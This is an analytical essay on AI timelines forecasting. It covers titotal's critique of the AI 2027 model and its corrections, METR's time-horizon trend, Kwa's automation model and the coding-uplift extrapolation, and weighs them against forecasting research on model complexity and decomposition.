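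The AI Futures Project traced this to the coding error that had made its median nine months too early. The formula Lifland had intended never falls below 1. To check that formula, the project collected estimates of how much past AIs had sped up research, before looking at the corrected formula's values for those AIs. The two roughly agreed. But the estimates were guesses by Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three of the project's trainees. The check shows that the team's guess about the future is consistent with its guesses about the past, but nobody had measured either.

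Time horizons offer a better test, because METR had measured them. titotal found that with the published code, the superexponential curve fitted the horizons of earlier AIs badly and the exponential curve fitted them only moderately well. Correcting the error made the superexponential curve fit much better, but made the exponential curve fit the earliest AIs worse. The project said the good fit was largely luck, since it hadn't run the model backwards before publishing, which would have revealed the error.

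A rough calculation shows that two curves can both fit past progress tolerably well and still give very different forecasts. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had an 80% horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15 minutes about 57 months later, after almost nine doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential curve, extended backwards, takes 69 months to cover those doublings. A constant doubling time of seven months takes 62, and a constant 4.5 months takes 40. The superexponential curve and the seven-month doubling time are both tolerably close to the actual 57 months, but from 15 minutes onwards the superexponential curve takes 29 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold, while the seven-month doubling time takes 69. The AI Futures Project also gives little weight to the oldest measurements and doubts that GPT-3 had any meaningful horizon at all.

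Zvi's general objection is that titotal demands too close a match with past data. He argues that the superexponential curve describes something the authors expect to happen later, so it needn't fit years in which AI gave researchers little help. An AI agent might be useless until it passes some threshold and then become useful very quickly. He also thinks titotal, as a physicist, is holding AI forecasts to the standards of physics.

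Zvi is right that past data can't rule out a change in the trend, but checking a model against the past can still reveal mistakes, even if a good fit shows little about the future. Asking what a model implies about 2022 is a modest demand, and here it exposed a nine-month error that the authors had missed. Zvi himself accepted titotal's point about the speed-up and said this part of the model needed reworking.

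### A fit and a graph that were not the model

The simulation used the forecasters' own dates for RE-Bench saturation instead of the fitted curve, and titotal objected that the two differed a good deal. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier, in mid to late 2025, and Lifland's range extended to 2031. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word and apologised after learning that one of its tables listed the forecasters' dates. titotal still thought the text suggested that the simulation used the curve.

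Lifland defended the adjustments. He thought the range around the fit included too little uncertainty, because it reflected only uncertainty about the highest possible score. The forecasters also knew that METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. When titotal tried letting the data determine the highest possible score, the result was about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions score 1.0. Lifland saw no sense in giving weight to such a curve.

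Lifland has the better argument on that narrow question, because a fit that contradicts known scores is worse than an informed guess. But the guess still needs to be justified. The forecast's claim that changing the ceiling made little difference was true within the range tested, from 1.75 to 2.25. However, titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5, the score defined as saturation. Zvi thought the ceiling wasn't worth arguing about, since any value well above human performance gives similar results.

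Because the time horizon step started at saturation, the forecasters also had to guess what the doubling time would be by then. Their range had a median of three months, down from the 4.5 months they had estimated for March 2025. They shortened it partly because growth might be superexponential, but the program also used the shorter time in its exponential runs, where every doubling is supposed to take equally long. The AI Futures Project agreed that this wasn't ideal and that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, and it left that step out of its next model.

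titotal's complaint about publicity concerned a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed time horizons rising to the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it, and both pointed to new AIs whose horizons lay near the line as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. The line didn't come from either model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the models used 10%. The original graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

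Lifland told titotal that the line was meant to give a rough idea of the model. He then compared it with simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that it wasn't representative. The team later discovered that the code behind the graph didn't match its caption. The code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

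The project apologised, but argued that the mistake had understated its case. The line showed higher horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new AIs that landed on the line were ahead of the model. That may be so, but the project acknowledged that those results were mostly evidence of how fast horizons were doubling, and only weak evidence of whether the doublings were getting shorter.

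### Six curves through eleven points

titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One was superexponential in the authors' sense, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a shrink rate of 8.4%. The other also grew faster than an exponential, but without an end date. The two fitted about equally well. By 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

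titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and read off when they would pass the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues from the fast 2024–25 rate, and each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The April model's superexponential curve, with AI's help and Jurkovic's medians | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
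| The 2024–25 rate is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth gradually speeds up, as fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and didn't consider them equally likely. The 10-hour ceiling was an arbitrary choice. Some of the curves also fit only if the reader accepts a reason to ignore the older AIs, for example that their horizons were too short to mean anything. Even so, the same few measurements are compatible with a superhuman coder within about a year, in ten years, or never.

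When two curves fit the data equally well, the data don't change their relative odds. The 11 data points therefore contributed little to Lifland's even split between superexponential and exponential growth, which came from arguments about which skills long tasks require. The AI Futures Project later agreed that the points weren't strong evidence either way.

The project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on its own blog. Lifland did say that, if growth is superexponential, he found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than the model's. Zvi thought it obvious that many curves fit, and noted that the forecasters were drawing on much more than METR's data. He added that AI progress has followed neat curves remarkably often, and that 2028 and 2029 feature prominently even in forecasts from simple curves fitted to past data. Both points are fair, but the forecasters'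 other considerations were mostly judgements too.

### What the authors conceded

The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty scheme for critics. It corrected the write-up in several places and withdrew one of its arguments for superexponential growth. The argument was that companies had begun releasing AIs sooner after training them, which supposedly meant that the real trend was speeding up even more than the public one. titotal showed that this change implied the opposite. If companies used to hold their AIs back for longer, the early AIs are older than their release dates suggest, so progress since then has taken longer than it appears.

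With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the time horizon model's median by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Nine of the 27 months came from fixing the error titotal had found. The other 18 came from changes Lifland had made in May, mostly in response to Johnson. About 13 of those 18 months came from allowing for diminishing returns to research. Lifland had at first replied that titotal's criticisms wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median, but he later added that they plausibly would.

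The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April models had. By the project's next update, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, 2026).

The project described corrections of this size as normal in a young field. Its example was Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which had influenced its own work. Correcting some of that model's key inputs had moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. This is a good defence against the charge of unusual carelessness, but it is also a reason not to take the date from any such model very precisely, since checking moved one model's date by a decade and the other's by two years.

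The team still considered adjustments based on judgement better than a bad fit, and it decided that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Lifland still thought that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had been a serious possibility, and his revised models from May put the probability at roughly 25% to 40%. A reader who was very confident that growth had no built-in superexponential tendency, but who accepted everything else, would still get more than 10%. Changing that one disputed judgement could therefore reduce the probability by more than half, but would not make it negligible.

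### What sampling and sensitivity analysis can show

Drawing the inputs at random thousands of times does nothing to settle such disputes. Write x for a complete set of inputs, p(x) for the forecaster's distribution over them, and f(x) for the date the program calculates from them. The probability of a superhuman coder by date t is

P(t) = ∫ p(x) · 1[f(x) ≤ t] dx

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The forecaster supplies both p and f. Random sampling is just a practical way to estimate the integral, and with N runs its standard error is

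√(P(1 − P) / N)

Lifland used 5,000 runs to measure the effect of each of his changes in May. With that many runs, the standard error on a probability of 30% is about 0.65 percentage points, and a hundred times as many would reduce it to 0.065. Correcting the model, by contrast, had moved the probability by 25 points.

The simulation is still worth running because it shows a forecaster what her beliefs imply, and few people can combine a dozen wide ranges in their heads. If she is unsure whether a doubling takes three months or nine, sampling carries that uncertainty through to the predicted date. But once the inputs and code are fixed, the simulation produces the same distribution whether a superhuman coder is two years away or fifty, so its output has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and adds no evidence. Any evidence for the forecast comes from the inputs or the argument that connects them.

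A sensitivity analysis measures how far the result moves when one input changes. The table below shows this for the simpler April model, with every input except the one named held at Lifland's median. The results are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and they exclude any speed-up from AI and the extra months for cost and speed.

| Input changed | Values tried | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth, 10% shrink rate |
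|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medians | 73 | 37 |
| Starting horizon | 30 minutes down to 7.5 | 69 to 78 | 36 to 38 |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 to 104 | 28 to 41 |
| Time for the first doubling | 2.5 to 9 months | 41 to 147 | 21 to 74 |

titotal had also criticised the authors for giving the starting horizon no range. They answered that a range wouldn't have much effect, and the table bears them out. The time for the first doubling matters a great deal on either curve. The threshold matters a great deal on one and much less on the other, so a reader can't judge how important one guess is without knowing the others. Changing inputs one at a time can miss such combinations.

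A sensitivity analysis shows where better evidence would help most, but not which value of an input is right. Choosing which values to test is also a judgement, and a narrow range can make an important input seem unimportant.

The AI Futures Model has the same weakness as its predecessor. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa found that changing d, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, could by itself move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate d precisely, and thought that even rough estimates of coding uplift would do more to narrow the range of dates.

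Those 21 years roughly measure how far apart two readers' forecasts can be if they disagree about Lifland's argument for superexponential growth but agree on every other input. They are not the model's own range of uncertainty, because Lifland considers some values of d much more likely than others.

Kwa built a model with eight inputs instead of 33 and tested its sensitivity by changing one input at a time while drawing the others at random. The median date at which AI does 99% of AI research and development depended heavily on only two inputs, how quickly software gets harder to improve and how much AI must improve to take over more of the work. Setting the first to 0.9, near the top of its range, still gave a median of 2034. But Kwa deliberately ruled out superexponential growth and did not use time horizons, so the analysis could not measure the effect of either.

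## What do simpler trend extrapolations predict, and what do they assume?

Readers can compare the AI Futures Model (AIFM) with three simpler models. METR's March 2025 paper extends a straight line to the date when AI reaches a one-month time horizon. Kwa's model, from February 2026, predicts when AI will do 99% of AI research and development. The AI Futures Project's uplift model, from August 2026, has only three inputs and predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive. The predicted events differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the central estimates all fall between 2028 and 2032.

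### METR's straight line

Kwa, West and colleagues plotted the 50% time horizons of the leading AI models against their release dates. The revised version of their paper covers 12 such models, from GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 (April 2025), with a horizon of 110 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which amounts to fitting an exponential curve to the horizon. The doubling time was 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

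The team's first data covered only nine models, from 2023 and 2024. Horizons seemed to double about every six months across all nine, but about every three months among the 2024 models alone. The team decided that extrapolating from so short a period would not be robust, so it wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could do some of these, which extended the record back to 2019.

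Turning the trend into a date takes one more number, the horizon that matters. If H0 is a model's horizon, H* the threshold and D the doubling time, then

wait = D × log2(H* / H0)

The team chose a threshold of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. A month is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings. In the paper's worked example, each doubling takes 218 days, so eight doublings take 4.8 years and end in autumn 2029. The line through all the models gives a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

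The formula shows why the team cared more about the slope than about any one model's horizon. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would reach the threshold one doubling, or 0.6 years, later, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, AI would reach it 4.8 years later.

The team used a plain exponential because it fitted very well (R² of at least 0.96) with two adjustable numbers. A linear curve and a hyperbola fitted badly, and with 12 data points, a more flexible curve would probably fit noise. The team also considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially, but if the extra growth is slow enough, this curve looks like an ordinary exponential. A curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first, and the team could not tell from the data when a plateau might come.

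The two-year interval leaves out future changes in the trend and the differences between METR's tasks and real work, which the team considered its main sources of uncertainty, so the line was not its full forecast. The team expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat and better training for long tasks to speed it up. It also thought AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, well short of a month. It therefore expected the growth rate to change before horizons reached the threshold, but considered it beyond the paper's scope to estimate by how much.

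In a note published by METR (2026) the following January, Kwa warned that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. Kwa still stood by the forecast that horizons would double every six or seven months and reach one month in 2030, although they had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, roughly twice the forecast rate.

### Kwa's eight inputs

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand than the AIFM and didn't depend on time horizons. It has two equations. The first describes how software efficiency, S, grows:

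dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β), where R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

R is research output, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output increases with extra labour and computing power. As in the AIFM, β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve.

The term L / (1 − f) represents AI's help. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it fast enough not to delay the rest, so people can concentrate on what remains. Each remaining task gets twice as much human labour if AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as much if it does 99%. But extra labour has diminishing returns. With α at about 0.21, from the middle of Kwa's ranges, 100 times the labour makes research only about 2.6 times as productive.

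The second equation gives the fraction of tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(CS) − ln E)))

Here CS is effective compute, E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. The curve is S-shaped and approaches 100% without reaching it.

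METR's write-up lists these inputs:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Fraction of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of improving software, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
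| Computing power | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slows from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 |

A rough calculation with middle values for the inputs comes close to the simulation's median of 2032. If AI did 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold before AI does 99%. It was growing 13-fold a year, from a fivefold gain in software efficiency and a 2.6-fold gain in computing power. At that rate, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. The simulation instead draws the uncertain inputs at random and slows the growth of computing power after 2029.

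The model's forecast therefore depends mostly on the S-shaped curve and the current growth of effective compute. It depends much less on the feedback from AI to research, which gets most of the attention in debates about timelines. When one commenter switched off software progress, the model still reached 99% automation by 2045.

Kwa deliberately makes three assumptions that delay the date. Progress has no built-in superexponential tendency, AI never takes over all of the research (in the AIFM, it eventually does all of the coding), and no task can substitute for another (the AIFM allows a little substitution). Kwa also makes one simplification that makes the date earlier. In Kwa's model, unlimited labour would bring unlimited progress even with fixed computing power, whereas in the AIFM progress would hit a ceiling. Kwa thinks this makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to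 computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period.

Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong conclusion from about 15 hours of work on inputs that Kwa called "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". In the rough calculation above, moving 1/v across its range moves the date from the end of 2028 to the spring of 2034. Kwa's colleague David Rein would have started that range at 2.1 instead of 1.5, which removes the dates before 2030. A member of the AIFM team thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's forecast.

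Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but thought this probably wasn't feasible. The model's main effect is the automation of AI research, and AI automated very little of it before 2025. Even a perfect match with earlier years would be almost no evidence about the value of v, which strongly affects the predicted date.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues described a third kind of trend, the rise in how much faster people code with AI. They said it would be significantly better to extrapolate than METR's trend if someone could establish the size of the speedup and how quickly it was growing. By August the AI Futures Project had built a model on this idea.

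An engineer whom AI doesn't help has a coding uplift of 1. The model therefore measures the benefit as the uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a constant rate. If U0 is the uplift today, U* the uplift at the Automated Coder and D the doubling time, then

wait = D × log2((U* − 1) / (U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

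The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Input changed | Value | Where the value comes from | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift today | 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| Uplift today | 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| Uplift today | 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 24 |
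| Uplift today | 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |
| Doubling time | 2 months | Anthropic's surveys at face value | 8 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | The same surveys, adjusted for an unusually capable model | 15 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | Illustration | 30 |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder | 10 | Illustration | 16 |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder | 32 | Median of the full AIFM | 25 |

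The threshold matters much less here than it did for time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of 80, but raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters a great deal if it is close to 1, because going from 1.04 to 1.2 takes more than two doublings. METR thought its study understated the true figure because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

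The wait is proportional to the doubling time, and the evidence for the doubling time is thin. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore grew from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one roughly every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The AI Futures Project suspects that the staff overestimate their uplift. But if they exaggerate the benefit by the same factor in each survey, the factor cancels out and the doubling time doesn't change.

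But the two surveys may not be comparable. The earlier figure is a median among staff selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is longer than either survey estimate, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that the benefit doubles more slowly. His threshold of 20 also depends on the AIFM. He started from that model's 32 and lowered it because the AIFM doesn't account for the fact that AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people.

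The team also had trouble estimating past uplift. On the blog Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author explained that nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up software research, so the team's figure was "more of an educated guess". The team had since lowered its estimate for April 2025. Revising a trend's starting point also changes its slope, even if nothing has happened to AI.

### Is a simple model more objective?

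Modelers have fewer chances to steer the answer with three inputs than with 33, but they can still choose those three with the answer in mind. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his own uplift inputs.

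In a discussion of titotal's critique, LessWrong user Thane Ruthenis saw a larger difference. Ruthenis thought that when capable people find functions that match their intuitions, they provide a completely different kind of evidence than when they extend a measured trend, such as METR's.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had helped with *AI 2027*, didn't think METR's trend could support a forecast on its own. It has few data points, and METR's tasks have clear specifications and, in effect, prewritten tests. Habryka expected other kinds of work, such as writing or graphic design, to give drastically different curves. To get from a one-year horizon to automated AI research, a forecaster must assume a great deal about how widely AI's abilities generalise. He thought this step only made sense to someone who already had a much more detailed picture of AI, and that the trend was useful as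 a check on that picture. He saw the *AI 2027* timelines model similarly. In the comments on Zvi's analysis, he compared it to a rough estimate a writer makes partway through a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo called this somewhat accurate, but thought it understated the model's influence.

Ruthenis agreed that a one-year horizon is different from automated research. But METR's results still favour some hypotheses over others, regardless of what the forecaster finds intuitive.

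METR's own experiments support Ruthenis on the rate of progress. Kwa, West and colleagues scored their longer tasks by how many of 16 features of messy real-world work they had, such as changing conditions or having no way to check an answer. Each extra feature lowered AI's success rate by about eight percentage points, but success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. This steady rate may not extend to much messier work, because the average task had a score of 3.2 and none scored above 8, while the team put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15.

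Habryka's objection is stronger when applied to the level AI has reached. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when AI had to operate a computer by sight. If those horizons also double every seven months, they are three to four years behind. The measured level also depends on whose work is timed. On a set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict. At the same doubling rate, AI would therefore be able to do a month of the maintainers' work 16 to 29 months after it could do a month of the contractors' work.

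Even someone who accepts METR's metric must choose which AI models to include in the trend and where to stop extrapolating. The dates below start from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and use doubling times that METR estimated from different parts of its data.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | End of 2028 | Start of 2031 |
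| 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | Spring 2028 | Start of 2030 |
| 2024 models, all tasks | 143 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 2024 models, without the shortest tasks | About 3 months | End of 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

Extrapolations from the same research team's data thus give dates from the end of 2026 to the start of 2031. The first date is about half a year earlier than METR's published central estimate because it starts from o3, which was above the long-run trend line, rather than from the line itself.

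Recent models may not be a better guide to the near future. The horizons of the 2024 models rose from about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes for o1, mostly within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises. That may account for some of the fast growth in 2024, but it can't explain why growth stayed fast in 2025, when horizons were well beyond 30 minutes. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out a different weakness in the later growth. METR has only estimates of the human time for most of its longer tasks, and a systematic error in these estimates could make the acceleration look larger or smaller than it was.

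The task length and success rate that a forecast requires can matter as much as the choice of data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, extends METR's trend to a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. Going from a workday to a workyear takes eight doublings, or more than four and a half years at seven months each. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% on tasks of a given length adds about 14 months, according to Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a blog post, used the same trend to get a range of mid-2030 to 2040 for human-level AI, on the grounds that an important new idea might take as long as a PhD thesis. The post argued that METR's plot didn't justify a forecast of superintelligence before 2030.

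The shape of a curve can also depend on the metric's definition. METR measures how long a task AI can do with a fixed chance of success, and that trend looks exponential. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares AI's reliability with that of people, who also fail more often at longer tasks, and argues that the trend then looks hyperbolic, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date. A forecaster who accepts that definition gets, without adding any inputs, a curve like the one titotal criticised in *AI 2027*.

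Some of METR's choices affect a model's measured horizon but hardly affect the trend. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but METR's logistic curve gave it a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed at every task between two and four hours. This is a good reason not to rank models by small differences in their horizons, but a weaker objection to the trend. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* reports that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce exponential growth in horizons.

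The number of inputs is a poor guide to how much of a forecast is opinion. METR's trend line and the uplift model both need only three numbers to produce a date, but METR's line relies less on judgement. METR measured the starting horizon and the past doubling time, and only the threshold is purely a judgement. In the uplift model, all three numbers involve judgement.

Forecasters can also test METR's trend line by fitting it to only part of the data. METR's team checked that the trend from 2023 to 2025 agreed with the longer one from 2019, and *The Customer Is the Builder* fits the trend to older models and compares its predictions with newer ones. Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, but failing would have been a warning. Forecasters can't yet test the uplift model this way, because the main evidence for its trend is two staff surveys, and an exponential curve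 can fit any two points exactly.

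## What does forecasting research say about complex models and judgement?

Nobody can fully score a forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive until one does. But researchers have compared many thousands of forecasts in business, economics and technology with what happened. Most of their results concern quantities that are measured repeatedly, so they apply only partly to a one-time event.

### Simple and complex methods

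In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Green and Armstrong collected 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was more accurate or about as accurate in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

The 81 comparisons include ties, and Green and Armstrong, who rated the methods' complexity themselves, called their estimate crude. They also use an unusual definition of complexity, under which a method is complex if the people who use its forecasts can't understand and explain it, however few variables it has. Breaking a problem into parts counts as simplifying it, so even a model with 33 inputs could be simple. The April 2025 timelines models probably wouldn't count as simple, because even the people who built them hadn't realised that the models assumed no diminishing returns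 to research.

Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. The organisers hold back the latest part of many data series and score entrants' forecasts of it. Green and Armstrong calculated that, over 1,001 series in the first competition, the two simplest suitable methods had percentage errors 34% smaller than those of 16 more complex methods. One of the two predicted no change apart from seasonal variation. The advantage of simple methods was 27% in the second competition and barely 1% in the third, perhaps because entrants had learned to use simple methods.

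The pattern changed in the fourth competition, where methods that used machine learning took the top two places. The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The fifth competition used 42,840 series of Walmart sales (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). The best entries used machine learning and beat the strongest simple benchmark by more than 20%. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022, *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*) consider this strong evidence against four decades of advice to keep methods simple. But only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, so a user who picked a complex entry at random would probably have done worse than with the simple method.

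The Walmart data suited complex methods because a program could learn from one product how promotions and holidays affect thousands of others, and entrants could test each idea on past sales before submitting it. Someone forecasting AI has about a dozen time horizons from one trend and can't test most of their inputs. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, argue that no simple rule for choosing a method works regardless of the data. With so little data, the older advice to start with a simple method seems safer for AI, although nearly all the evidence for that advice comes from forecasts over weeks or months.

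### Why a better fit can give a worse forecast

A flexible curve can follow random noise in past measurements, which improves its fit to the past and makes its forecasts worse. This is called overfitting. Statisticians describe the trade-off by dividing the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the average error a method would make if it were applied many times to fresh data. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved trend has a large bias. Variance measures how much the forecast would change from one set of data to the next. Noise is the randomness in the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

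Suppose a forecaster has 12 equally spaced measurements with independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, and wants to predict the trend eight steps after the last one. If she fits a straight line, the standard deviation of her prediction is about 1.2σ. If she adds a squared term to let the line bend, it rises to about 4.8σ. The curve always fits the 12 points at least as well as the line, even if the true trend is straight. But the squared term reduces the expected squared error of the prediction only if the true bend is larger than the standard error of its estimate from the 12 points. METR's choice of a straight line on a logarithmic scale makes sense on these grounds, but a real bend too small to detect in the data could still make a large difference several years later.

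This argument applies to inputs that a forecaster fits to data, but most inputs in the timelines models are guesses. Suppose a factor really delays a milestone by 12 months, and the rest of the forecast is right. Leaving the factor out makes the forecast 12 months too early, so adding any guess between zero and 24 months makes it more accurate. In general, a guessed delay improves such a forecast if it is between zero and twice the true delay. This supports Lifland's case for including unmeasured factors, at least when the forecaster knows whether they delay the milestone or bring it forward.

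The rule can fail when a model leaves out several factors. If one missing factor delays the milestone by 12 months and another brings it forward by 12, a forecast that ignores both is exactly right. Adding only one, even with a perfect estimate, creates an error of a year. Trend lines often work because the past trend already includes the combined effect of many factors that nobody has listed.

### More inputs, wider ranges

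Adding detail to a model in the hope of a more precise answer can make the answer less certain when there are no data to check the model against. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*. They counted the inputs that noticeably affect a model's result, and measured how much of the result's variance comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. They then generated more than two million artificial models with different shapes and numbers of inputs. The range of results tended to widen as influential inputs and interactions increased. Extra inputs didn't always have this effect, and some models of very different complexity had equally wide ranges.

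One of the real-world models that Puy and colleagues examine tracks radioactive material as it leaks from a waste store, passes through a protective buffer and then rock, and reaches people through drinking water. The number of influential inputs rises from one at the store to six at the end, and uncertainty grows at every stage, most of all in the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators would do better to limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer than the dose people eventually receive. Similarly, in an AI forecast that runs from coding to research to superintelligence, each stage adds ways for the forecast to be wrong, so the date for the first stage deserves the most trust.

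But a wider range isn't necessarily a worse forecast. Scientists have about 50 equations for a quantity used to estimate how much water a crop needs, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. A model that uses one equation gives a narrower range only because it leaves out the disagreement. A simple AI model that omits a disputed factor can give a misleadingly narrow range for the same reason. If a very detailed model gives a narrow range, a reader should ask whether its author made the input ranges too narrow.

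### Breaking a question into parts

One way to estimate how many piano tuners work in a city is to multiply guesses about households, pianos and tunings, a method called decomposition. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested when this improves on guessing the answer directly. The researchers recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and gave them ten quantities to estimate. Some guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated parts that the researchers then multiplied. In the table, an error of 2 means the typical estimate was twice or half the true value.

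| Quantity | True value | Error of direct guesses | Error using parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
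| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, often by a lot, but made them worse for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected it to help mainly with very large and uncertain numbers, for which people have little intuition. They also thought the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer, and multiplying the parts increased the disagreement.

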